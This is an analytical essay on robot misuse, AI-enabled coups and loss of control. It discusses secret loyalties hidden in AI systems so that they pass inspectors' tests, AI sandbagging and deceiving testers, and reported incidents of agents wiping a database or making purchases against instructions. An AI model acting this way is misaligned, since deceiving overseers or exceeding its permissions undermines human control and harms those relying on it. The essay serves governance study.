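# Can humans be relied on to use powerful robots well? Misuse by makers and controllers, weighed against loss of control

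## The question and the terms it needs

A robot is a machine that acts in the physical world under software control. Delivery vehicles, warehouse arms, armed drones and humanoid machines all count. As artificial intelligence (AI) makes such machines more capable, writers on AI governance, the study of how societies should steer and restrain the technology, worry about two things: that humans will lose control of the machines, and that some humans will keep control and do harm with it. The worry about humans who keep control has a simple form:

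1. Capable robots will do, near enough, what some person tells them to do.
2. Some of the people who give the orders will want to do serious harm.
3. Nothing guarantees that everybody else can stop them.
4. So capable robots may do serious harm on human orders, even if no robot ever malfunctions.

The reasoning holds, but the conclusion is weak. It shows only that people may misuse robots, not how likely they are to do so. People cross bridges without a guarantee that they will stand. The same argument would also work for kitchen knives. If robots deserve a separate worry, it must be because of how much harm one person can order and how quickly others can step in, which the argument leaves out. Nobody seriously disputes that some people will want to do harm. The premise that robots will obey is more open to dispute. Anyone who expects capable robots to escape human control altogether will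 reject it, and will no longer see misuse as the main problem.

People who ask whether humans will use robots well often conflate two questions, whether most people would use them well and, if so, whether a good majority is enough. Evidence that people are mostly decent helps answer only the first. In a town with a thousand robot owners, 999 might never hurt anyone. If the worst the remaining owner can order is a broken window, the majority is enough. If he commands ten thousand machines, or one machine that can do something irreversible, the decency of the other 999 doesn't protect the town unless they also have some power to stop him. Safeguards can also make up for bad intentions. Banks do business in cities with plenty of would-be thieves because the banks have vaults and the cities have courts.

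### One injury, four explanations

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her leg. The injury could have at least four different causes.

In one of them, the owner told the robot to do it because he has a quarrel with her. This is misuse: a person deliberately uses an AI system or robot to cause harm that others have good reason to object to. The definition specifies "good reason" because police who use a robot to pin down a gunman also harm someone deliberately, and most people would not call that misuse. A fair number of the arguments about armed robots are about whether others have good reason to object to the harm.

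The owner in this story is the controller, the person who gives the robot its orders. The maker, who designed or trained it, may be someone else and may be the one at fault, since a manufacturer could build in a command that makes the robot attack. Definitions differ on whether that counts as misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". That definition is sensible for a developer deciding which users to lock out, but it excludes harm the developer intends, so it is too narrow for asking whether makers as well as controllers deserve trust. One person can also fill both roles if the robot runs on an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters anyone can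 download, run and alter, because the person who gives the orders can then retrain the robot too.

Suppose instead that the owner means no harm. The company rewarded the robot during training for punctual deliveries, and it learned to keep going when people were in the way. This is misalignment, which means that the system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that governments initiated, describes two ways misalignment can arise. People may give the system a goal that poorly matches what they meant, as with punctuality here. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old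 spot. If a robot hits someone because there is mud on its camera, Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake. They use "misalignment" only for cases in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though they define "knowingly" very broadly.

In another version, an operator at the depot sees what is happening and presses the stop button, but the robot carries on. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Its extreme form is AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower humanity. Misuse and misalignment describe where the harmful behaviour came from, while loss of control describes whether anybody could end it, so loss of control can occur alongside either. An owner who orders the attack and also disables the stop button has misused the robot and caused a very small loss of control.

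Finally, the company may have skipped its braking tests because a rival was about to launch in the same city. Nobody wanted anyone hurt, and the managers would have run the tests if they had had no competitor. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and competition, with no single culprit and no malfunction. The skipped tests are a mixed case because the brakes did fail, but competitive pressure is the reason a robot with those brakes was on the street.

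### Aligned with whom?

Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what some person or group wants it to do. An aligned robot can still be clumsy, since it only has to try. The definition is empty unless it specifies whose wishes count. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the usual narrow version, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its "designers/users want it to do". But designers and users can want different things. The robot that broke a leg on its owner's orders was aligned with the owner, but not with the pedestrian, nor with the manufacturer if the manufacturer wanted safe deliveries.

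Calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without naming the alignment target, the person or group whose wishes the system follows. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, whether a system accomplishes the goals of the entity that operates it, from social alignment, which also covers the effects on everybody else. They regard direct alignment as mostly a matter of more robust implementation. Social alignment fails because what is good for one person conflicts with what is good for the group, and better engineering does not settle such conflicts. They argue that societies must do so by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and designing new norms for the AI systems themselves. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling (2025) identify four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society)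 and examine the relationship between each pair. Yet *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of how researchers specify alignment in practice, found that they frequently leave the target population underdefined.

The narrow and direct sense of alignment is the useful one for thinking about misuse, because calling a robot aligned in this sense doesn't imply approval of what it does. A robot can be perfectly aligned with a murderer, so progress on alignment can make misuse easier. An AI workforce or robot force has a singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to obey one person or small group above all else. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, put in during development, to serve one person or group. The buyer of a robot with a secret loyalty would wrongly believe he was its alignment target.

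Naming a target for each system is not enough either. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that systems that each satisfy their own target can still cause trouble collectively. Two fleets of delivery robots, each doing what its own company wants, could together make a pavement unusable. Neither company would have misused its robots, and the question "aligned with whom?" would have a respectable answer for every robot.

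### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 most people who wrote about risks from AI sorted them into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought that this division missed a great deal, and proposed adding what they called a structural perspective. They objected that people using the accident and misuse perspectives tend to look only at the last causal step before a harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Governments then focus on that step too. They write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, when they might have achieved more by acting earlier in the causal chain.

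Their best example resembles the delivery robot case. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Someone who looked only at the last step before the crash would have tried to improve the vision system and missed these pressures.

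Here the structure in which people worked made an AI system more dangerous. A technology can also affect the structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the railways in 1914. On one well-known but contested interpretation, their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it let one state track another's nuclear missiles, because even a government with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis.

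The test in these cases, which also applies elsewhere, is whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one agent had behaved differently. Without the owner who held a grudge, the pedestrian would have walked home, so the risk depended largely on that owner. If one delivery company had been persuaded to run its braking tests, a rival that skipped them might have put its robots on the same pavement a month earlier, leaving the risk much the same. Even from a structural perspective, a person who gives a murderous order is still a cause of the murder, and stopping that person is still worth doing. The structural perspective adds to the worry about misuse by raising questions about what happened before the order, such as why the machine was for sale to him and why it had no safeguard against such an order.

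The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar three-part classification. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks cover disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy. These are risks of general-purpose AI, and none of the eight headings mentions robots, so the classification needs some adapting to cover machines that can physically hurt people.

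It also does not quite match the 2019 division. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, which is the railway direction. They treat the Uber direction, in which competition makes developers careless, mainly as something that makes risks harder to manage, so the delivery robot with the untested brakes would probably count as a malfunction. Loss of control does not fit neatly under malfunctions because, as they acknowledge, someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or in the belief that less human control would be good. They describe the categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some critics object to separating misuse from misalignment at all.

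### Degrees of loss of control

The plain definition of loss of control covers both a delivery robot that ignores a stop button and an AI system that no government can switch off, which suggests that the definition is too coarse for some purposes. Official definitions differ on whether cases like the robot count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which on a literal reading includes the robot. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes the robot because someone can physically stop it.

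Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and misaligned goals, tried to bring order to this by looking at scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The result is a scale with three degrees:

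- Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. Examples from real life are a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions and an AI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

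Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and loss of control proper at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a threshold for national-level events in a 2011 US government risk assessment. The mildest of the 12 scenarios is put at about $30 billion. A broken leg falls far below the boundary, and so, probably, would a whole city's delivery robots ignoring their operators for an afternoon.

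The scale has two dimensions, severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues lacked separate data for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both, so in practice they ranked the scenarios by cost. They also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, so an AI takeover in which people survive but have no say in their future has no clear place on the scale. The scale is still useful because a fair comparison of misuse and loss of control has to hold the size of the harm roughly fixed. Comparing ordinary misuse, such as the man with the grudge, with strict loss of control makes misuse look trivial, while comparing a robot-backed tyranny with a wiped database makes loss of control look trivial.

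Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their demanding sense, although some of the relevant abilities had appeared in laboratory settings. They based this judgement on evidence published before December 2025, and AI has advanced since then.

### What robots add to software

Most of these definitions were developed with software in mind, and software can hurt people only indirectly, for example by persuading someone, opening a valve or steering a vehicle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They expect that an AGI without robots would have to work through humans or through simpler remote-controlled machines such as drones, and they consider many of the risks "particularly salient and pressing" for AGI robots.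 A robot can apply force directly. It can block a door, hold someone down or carry a gun, and if it is an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It can also do the guarding, building, loading and repairing that people with large plans have always needed others to do. That matters for an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group who rely on AI instead of human supporters. Software could plan the coup, but people or robots would still have to guard the parliament. Robots also have disadvantages compared with software. A program can copy itself in seconds, while every additional robot needs parts, a factory and electricity, and people can see and break a robot in the street. But part of the disadvantage is that robots depend on humans to make and repair them, and this dependence shrinks as robots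 take over that work.

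## How robots could free rulers and makers from needing other people

A ruler who wants to clear a public square by force has always needed many people to drive the trucks, carry the rifles, guard the prisoners and return to work the next day. Any of them can refuse, warn the victims, or work so slowly that the operation fails. Fear of this may stop a ruler from giving the order, even when most of them would have obeyed. Capable robots might remove the need for these helpers, both for rulers and for the people who build the robots.

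### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

In March 1917 crowds protesting about bread shortages and the war filled the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to end the disorder. On Sunday 11 March soldiers fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning men of the Volynsky Regiment, which had done some of the shooting, refused to go out again. They killed their commander and went to neighbouring barracks to recruit other regiments. By nightfall tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and three days later the tsar abdicated.

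In Moscow in August 1991, officers refused to attack a government. A group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. On paper, they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, surrounded by a crowd. The plotters wanted Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, to storm the building. Alpha's officers expected a bloodbath and refused, and the coup collapsed the next day.

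In Beijing in 1989, by contrast, a general's refusal did not stop the crackdown. When the Chinese leadership declared martial law in May, crowds blocked the first troops on their way into the city, and Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in. The leadership removed Xu, who later went to prison, and sent in his army without him, along with units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way through to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people at the very least.

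Three well-known cases show that refusal is an unreliable check, since some of the mutineers in Petrograd had fired on the crowd the day before. The cases can't show how often soldiers refuse, but they suggest that for refusal to work, it has to spread faster than leaders can replace the people refusing, as it did in Petrograd. In Beijing, one general's refusal achieved little because the leadership could find another general.

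The theory of military coups in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fits this pattern. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and political power, summarises it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Singh treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to kill their comrades or end up on the losing side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim becomes true. A minority of the army can win this way even if the majority would have preferred the old government. But a general who takes power still has to govern, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because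 dissatisfaction was so widespread across society.

Robots would not consider which side was likely to win unless someone designed them to. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first put online in 2014, Bill Hibbard (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". Debate about robot weapons at the time was largely about whether they would hit the wrong people. Hibbard expected them to aim better than human soldiers eventually, and thought rule by a few was the greater risk in the long run. However, he thought AI that chose its actions on the basis of human values in general would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite.

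### What the coup report assumes

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument. It covers AI in general, but its military scenarios depend on robots and drones that can replace soldiers.

Their main assumption is an AI that surpasses the best human experts, given the same amount of computation, in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They say this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but cite researchers and industry leaders who thought it plausible within five or ten years. If such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, they estimate that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They don't assume that a single company leads the field, that the country is a dictatorship, or that anyone has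 solved alignment. Alignment isn't required because a ruler who wrongly believed his robots were loyal could still carry out the coup before they turned on him.

They also assume that physical labour becomes cheap. They cite Todd's (2025) estimate, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once production has grown. A humanoid cost about $100,000 at the time, which is about $3.80 an hour if it works day and night for three years. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year costs the same again. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first and electricity about 3 cents, so the total is nearly $18.

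Todd then supposes that production grows a thousandfold and that every doubling cuts the manufacturing cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar power. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which brings the price down to roughly $10,000 and the hardware cost to 40 cents an hour. Maintenance again doubles that hourly cost. The cost of running the AI becomes negligible within six years if algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate for robots that do ordinary jobs, and it leaves out weapons, armour and losses in combat.

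Cheaper robots would help a private person with a factory attempt a coup much more than they would help a head of state. Running 10,000 robots around the clock for a year would cost about $1.6 billion at $18 an hour and less than $90 million at $1. Many governments could already pay the higher price, so cost is not what stops a head of state from replacing his guards with robots.

### Singular loyalty

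In most armies, loyalty is built over years through pay, promotion, oaths and habit, and a commander can lose it quickly. Forethought argues that an AI workforce could be loyal to one person simply because someone designed it to be.

Hibbard gives a formula that makes the idea exact. Suppose that an AI rates each possible outcome by adding up how much every person values it:

U = Σ c(d) · u(d)

Here u(d) is the value that person d places on the outcome, c(d) is the weight the AI gives that person, and the weights add up to 1. An AI that serves everyone equally gives each person the same weight. A company might weight people by the number of shares they own. In the extreme case, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0, so other people count only as far as that person cares about them. Real robots may never compute such a sum, but it shows how small a change in the specification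 could turn robots that serve the public into one person's private army.

Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this to happen by default. They expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ordinary ethical norms, especially in armies and governments, where many people will be watching. Their worry is that the pressure may fail, and their military scenario describes how:

1. Tension with a rival power is rising, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers.
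2. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief.
3. Everyone is in a hurry, because the rival may be automating its own army.
4. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict.
5. As a result, there are circumstances in which the robots will carry out an illegal order from the head of state, including one that makes a coup possible.

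A robot army could lead to a coup even if nobody was planning one when the robots arrived. The head of state may simply want an army that follows orders, as most commanders do, and realize later that he could use it to hold on to power illegally.

The weak point is the lack of a rule on whether robots should put the law or the head of state first. Suppose he orders them to surround the legislature, claiming that armed conspirators are inside. If he came first, they would obey, and if the law came first, they would have to judge whether the order was lawful, perhaps with only his account to go on. With neither ranked first, their behaviour would depend on whatever they happened to learn in training, and he could keep rewording the order until some version worked. Forethought adds that he could have AI help him write the justification. A human army can also be persuaded, but thousands of people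 have to believe the story, and some of them will call people they know at the legislature. If all the robots run the same software, wording that persuades one will probably persuade the rest.

The missing rule is hard to write because the head of state and the law both have real authority over an army, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the government may disagree about what the law is. One of the report's remedies, training robots to refuse unlawful orders, would require officers to trust a machine's legal judgement over a general's. Davidson told AXRP that nobody expects a drone to check whether its instructions are legal, so a president could present plain obedience as the normal arrangement. He thought the United States Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control over the military, but he was not confident that its text, read line by line, rules out a robot army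 that obeys the president, since its writers never considered one.

He imagines that a president with such an army would want to look legitimate and would use no more force than necessary, so there would be no massacre on the first day. The president would ignore one court ruling and then another. When people protested, the drones would send them home, which human troops might have refused to do. Officials who objected would lose their jobs, and some would go to jail.

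### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

A head of state can openly demand obedience because he has some claim to it. The chief executive of an AI company has no such claim on the army, so any military robots that served him would have to be secretly loyal to him. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create such secret loyalties.

In 2025, makers would have found it very hard to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty. In experiments, researchers had already trained AI systems to conceal their aims, but the deception was crude, and adding it to a prominent system would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. According to the report, this obstacle should shrink as AI takes over AI research. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could tell them to give the next generation a hidden loyalty. That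 generation would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until a descendant ended up in military robots. By the time the army's inspectors tested the robots, the tampering might lie several generations back, and AI systems loyal to the chief executive might have put great effort into preparing the robots to pass.

Exclusive access means a few people have decisive capabilities that everyone else lacks. The report predicts that access will narrow in two ways. Fewer organisations may be able to afford the most advanced AI, and the leader may pull further ahead once its systems speed up its research. Within an organisation, fewer people may be allowed to use the best systems, because those systems are dangerous and because AI has replaced the researchers who once needed them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), another report from Apollo Research, points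 out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and warns that this could allow people there to accumulate power undetected.

The three factors reinforce one another. A workforce openly loyal to a chief executive can build secret loyalties into the systems the company sells. Exclusive access makes those loyalties harder to find, because the inspectors have weaker AI than the person they are inspecting. A head of state with exclusive access also gets better advice on how to get obedient robots into the army and on whether they are obedient enough for him or her to risk a coup. Secret loyalty also creates exclusive access, because a system can work at full strength for the person it secretly serves while underperforming for other people or giving them bad advice.

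Forethought illustrates all three with a fictional scenario in which Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. His private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and outside testers can't find the tampering because no other organisation has comparable technology. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks built with these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

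At each stage of the story, people who could have stopped Reeves have already been replaced. The researchers might have talked to a journalist, the testers might have found the hidden loyalty, and human soldiers might have stayed in barracks, as Alpha did. But the story was written so that every step works, so it is no evidence of how often such a plan would succeed. It is more useful as a list of the points at which somebody would have to fail for the plan to succeed.

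### Four routes to an armed coup

Forethought describes four ways in which a person could turn military AI against a government:

- A flawed command structure lets a leader order openly loyal robots to seize power, as in the scenario with the missing rule.
- Secret loyalties let somebody outside the chain of command take over robots that the army believed were its own.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else breaks into military systems, disables some and uses the rest. This is easier if the same AI designed most of them and left the same faults in each.
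- Someone secretly builds an army. In the report's example, a company with huge factories and a robot workforce faces a government that wants to break it up, and the chief executive has the workers manufacture tiny drones that attack key officials.

Only the last route works if the state has not automated its own forces. It also requires the most capable technology, because the company has to invent years' worth of weapons in months and produce them without human help.

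None of the routes requires control of the whole army. According to the report, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson suggested on AXRP that robots loyal to a plotter might need to make up only about 10 per cent of the force, provided that the other 90 per cent did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis.

The 10 per cent figure depends heavily on that proviso. The historical evidence that small forces can win comes from human soldiers, who on Singh's theory stand aside because they are afraid of being on the losing side. A robot built to defend the legislature would have no such fear, and a radio announcement would not deter it. So 10 per cent is plausible for an army in which the other robots stop when their orders conflict, or in which the other soldiers are still human, but much less plausible if the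 remaining robots have firm instructions to resist. Designers may well prefer robots that stop when their orders conflict, since this is safer in most other situations, but it would be the wrong choice against a coup.

### Without a coup

A government could also lose its need for people slowly, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens fairly well in large part because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its police.

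They argue that police forces and armies tie a government to its people in two ways. First, a government that draws its soldiers from the population can't hurt that population too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, organisations and individuals within the security forces can refuse particular orders. Petrograd in 1917 is an example of both. Automation weakens both ties, and automated surveillance might let a government find and break up a protest before it grows large enough to matter. Revolution, the population's last resort, becomes less likely to succeed, so governments have less reason to fear it.

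Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. A government might automate its police because robots take no bribes and its army because a neighbour has automated, and each decision might be sensible. This is a structural risk, but it also makes misuse easier for whoever governs later. A president who inherits an automated police force, without having schemed to get it, may find that he can give orders his predecessors would never have dared to give, at little risk to himself.

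The argument's main evidence that rulers' dependence on people matters comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Their governments can often ignore citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This shows that the effect is real, but it is not inevitable. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. The comparison with robots is also imperfect, because even the richest oil monarchy has needed human guards. A state that needed neither taxpayers nor human guards would have no historical precedent, which makes the argument hard to test and is also part of the reason for concern.

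According to the coup report, AI systems and robots could also help a new ruler keep power after seizing it. The military government in Ghana gave way partly because it could not run the country without people who had stopped cooperating. If machines could do those people's work, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him win.

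### Fuel, repair and supply

Robots still depend on people for most of what keeps them running. People charge the batteries, replace the motors, mine the metal and run the power stations. If these people stop working, the robots will eventually stop too.

How long this will remain true is in dispute. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, debate how soon AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

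Lee's reasons are mostly practical. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker who lasts thirty years. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is known only to particular employees and isn't in any textbook. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the work that robots can't. He thinks that even if AI made all the decisions and directed humans through earpieces, it would probably still take tens of millions of people to keep a modern society going. Cotra replies that companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI on this kind of work, and that AI may become good enough at learning to pick up the rest by trial and error.

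A coup needs much less than they are arguing about, because the robots only have to work for a few nights. Charged batteries and a stock of spare parts might be enough for that. Afterwards the ruler can pay or threaten the human workers he still needs. An unarmed mechanic is also in a weaker position than the soldiers in Petrograd, who could turn their rifles on the government. He can only stop working, perhaps while a working robot guards him.

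The objection therefore casts considerable doubt on whether a ruler could do without people permanently, but little on whether someone could use robots to seize power. Forethought answers it by assuming that AI can automate physical as well as mental work, including work in factories. If Lee is closer to the truth than Cotra, robots could be good enough to guard a palace decades before they can run an economy. During that period, rulers would still have to bargain with the people who keep the economy running, though with fewer of them than before and from a stronger position.

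### Rivals with robots

If a president has robots, the courts, the regional governments and the opposition may have AI too. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use their AI to stop the plot.

Davidson replied that owning AI is different from controlling the state's machines. The government owns the military robots and decides what software they run, and a court cannot install its own software on them. Once officials have automated a government agency, an opponent's AI can analyse and criticise the agency's actions but has no legal authority to act in its place. Davidson conceded that people inside the system might interfere, particularly the technical staff who buy the robots and set up their software. Filan had also suggested that an admiral might win over the robots under his command, but several admirals would have to do it together.

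The speed of AI progress also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists takeover by the humans who control very advanced AI as a danger separate from AI takeover. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade while legislatures and courts kept working at their old speed. If events had moved ten times faster, they calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Legislatures would still need time to assemble and vote, even with excellent AI advisers.

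Davidson's answer is convincing for a country that puts all its armed robots under one command with one supplier, but it doesn't show that rival forces are useless. If separate commanders control different robots and different companies supply the software, a plotter has to subvert several systems at once. Forethought recommends spreading control in roughly this way. Rivals are a good defence as long as they command their own robots before the crisis begins, and AI that can only give advice is a poor substitute for those robots.

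### The robots that exist

The simplest objection is that robots can't do the work. Todd, who is optimistic about how fast production could grow, wrote in January 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. Manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. He thought converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year within five years, but only once the robots were good enough to be worth making. Without those factories, reaching that output would take about 17 years of doubling production every year.

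Reliability is a further problem. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers want machines that work 99.99 per cent of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Agility, a humanoid maker, had reportedly reached that standard in some specific applications, but not with a general-purpose robot. Six years before the debate, Lee had visited a delivery company whose pavement robots seemed to work very well and looked ready to spread everywhere. By the time of the debate the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere, and he could not say exactly why.

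Davidson and his co-authors accept all this about present robots, but their argument is explicitly about later ones. Davidson told AXRP that robot soldiers replacing human soldiers one for one are "just a simplification". He expects a real automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, many of which would not need hands. A drone that can frighten a crowd is easier to build than a robot that can fold a shirt, and a force that can lose a tenth of its machines and still hold a building does not need to meet a factory's standard of 99.99 per cent. But searching houses, making arrests and guarding prisoners without killing them are more like the work that humanoids did badly. The objection rules out the report's scenarios for the machines that these writers described, but it does not establish how long machines will remain so limited.

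### Why the maker has the harder task

The complexity of a real automated army would hinder a company more than a head of state. A president can insist on obedience from each system as the army buys it. A chief executive would have to keep his hidden influence in every system while contractors and military engineers checked the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible. Armies already worry about foreign spies inside AI companies, and their precautions would also work against a disloyal supplier.

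A secret loyalty also has to stay hidden as tests improve. On AXRP, Davidson imagined a company giving a model such a loyalty, and somebody inventing a better test five years later and running it on a stored copy. Filan argued that a maker who can build an AI that hides its true loyalty from everyone else should wonder whether it is hiding something from him too. If he were only 95 per cent sure of its loyalty to him, he would be risking the comfortable life he already has on a one in twenty chance of handing power to the machine.

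Davidson was not persuaded, because the maker could train the AI to deceive other people when they tested it, while keeping better tests of his own that it had never seen. A company that was about to release the system anyway would also have already accepted some of the risk. Davidson granted that a plotter would want to push his AI into the army faster than was prudent, so a real fear of misalignment might hold the plotter back.

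A head of state has less need for secrecy. He can ask publicly for robots that are loyal to him and give a respectable reason, and if the request is refused, he can do so without going to prison.

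## Many owners, few bad ones, and who should hold the robots

If the danger is one person commanding all the robots, a natural remedy is to spread them among many owners, so that anyone who tries to seize power has to face other people's robots. But the more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them shouldn't be trusted with a robot fleet.

Not every owner could do harm on a large scale. Here, a holder is someone who controls enough robots, or capable enough robots, to cause a catastrophe alone. A holder might own ten thousand armed drones, or a laboratory whose robots can do work that used to need trained biologists.

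### One in a hundred thousand

Suppose there are N holders, each with the same chance r of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and suppose they act independently. The chance that a particular holder does nothing terrible this year is 1 − r. The chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose the holders are all very trustworthy, and each has the same yearly chance r of causing a catastrophe, 1 in 100,000. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.1 per cent with 100 holders, about 9.5 per cent with 10,000, and 99.995 per cent with a million.

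The physician John Sotos used a version of this formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. When r is small, the median wait for the first catastrophe is about 0.7/(N × r) years. That is seven years for 10,000 holders who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Sotos put the number of people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and feared that biotechnology would raise the number enormously. To estimate how far, he counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years, and found about 1.5 million, of whom at most 180,000 had written five or more. Authorship is a loose proxy for the ability to do harm, and he grants that far fewer people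 engineer organisms.

Sotos's r covers accidents and stupidity as well as misuse. His calculation also stops at the first attack, which he assumes is fatal. He describes an earlier model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the population lasts 8,000 years on average before it dies out, probably because each attack also kills half of the potential attackers.

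### When holders are not independent

Now suppose r is 1 in 10,000 in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine, so the average is still 1 in 100,000. All the holders have the same good and bad years, perhaps because their robots run the same software and its safeguards sometimes fail. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe then falls from 9.5 to 6.3 per cent with 10,000 holders, and from near certainty to 10 per cent with a million.

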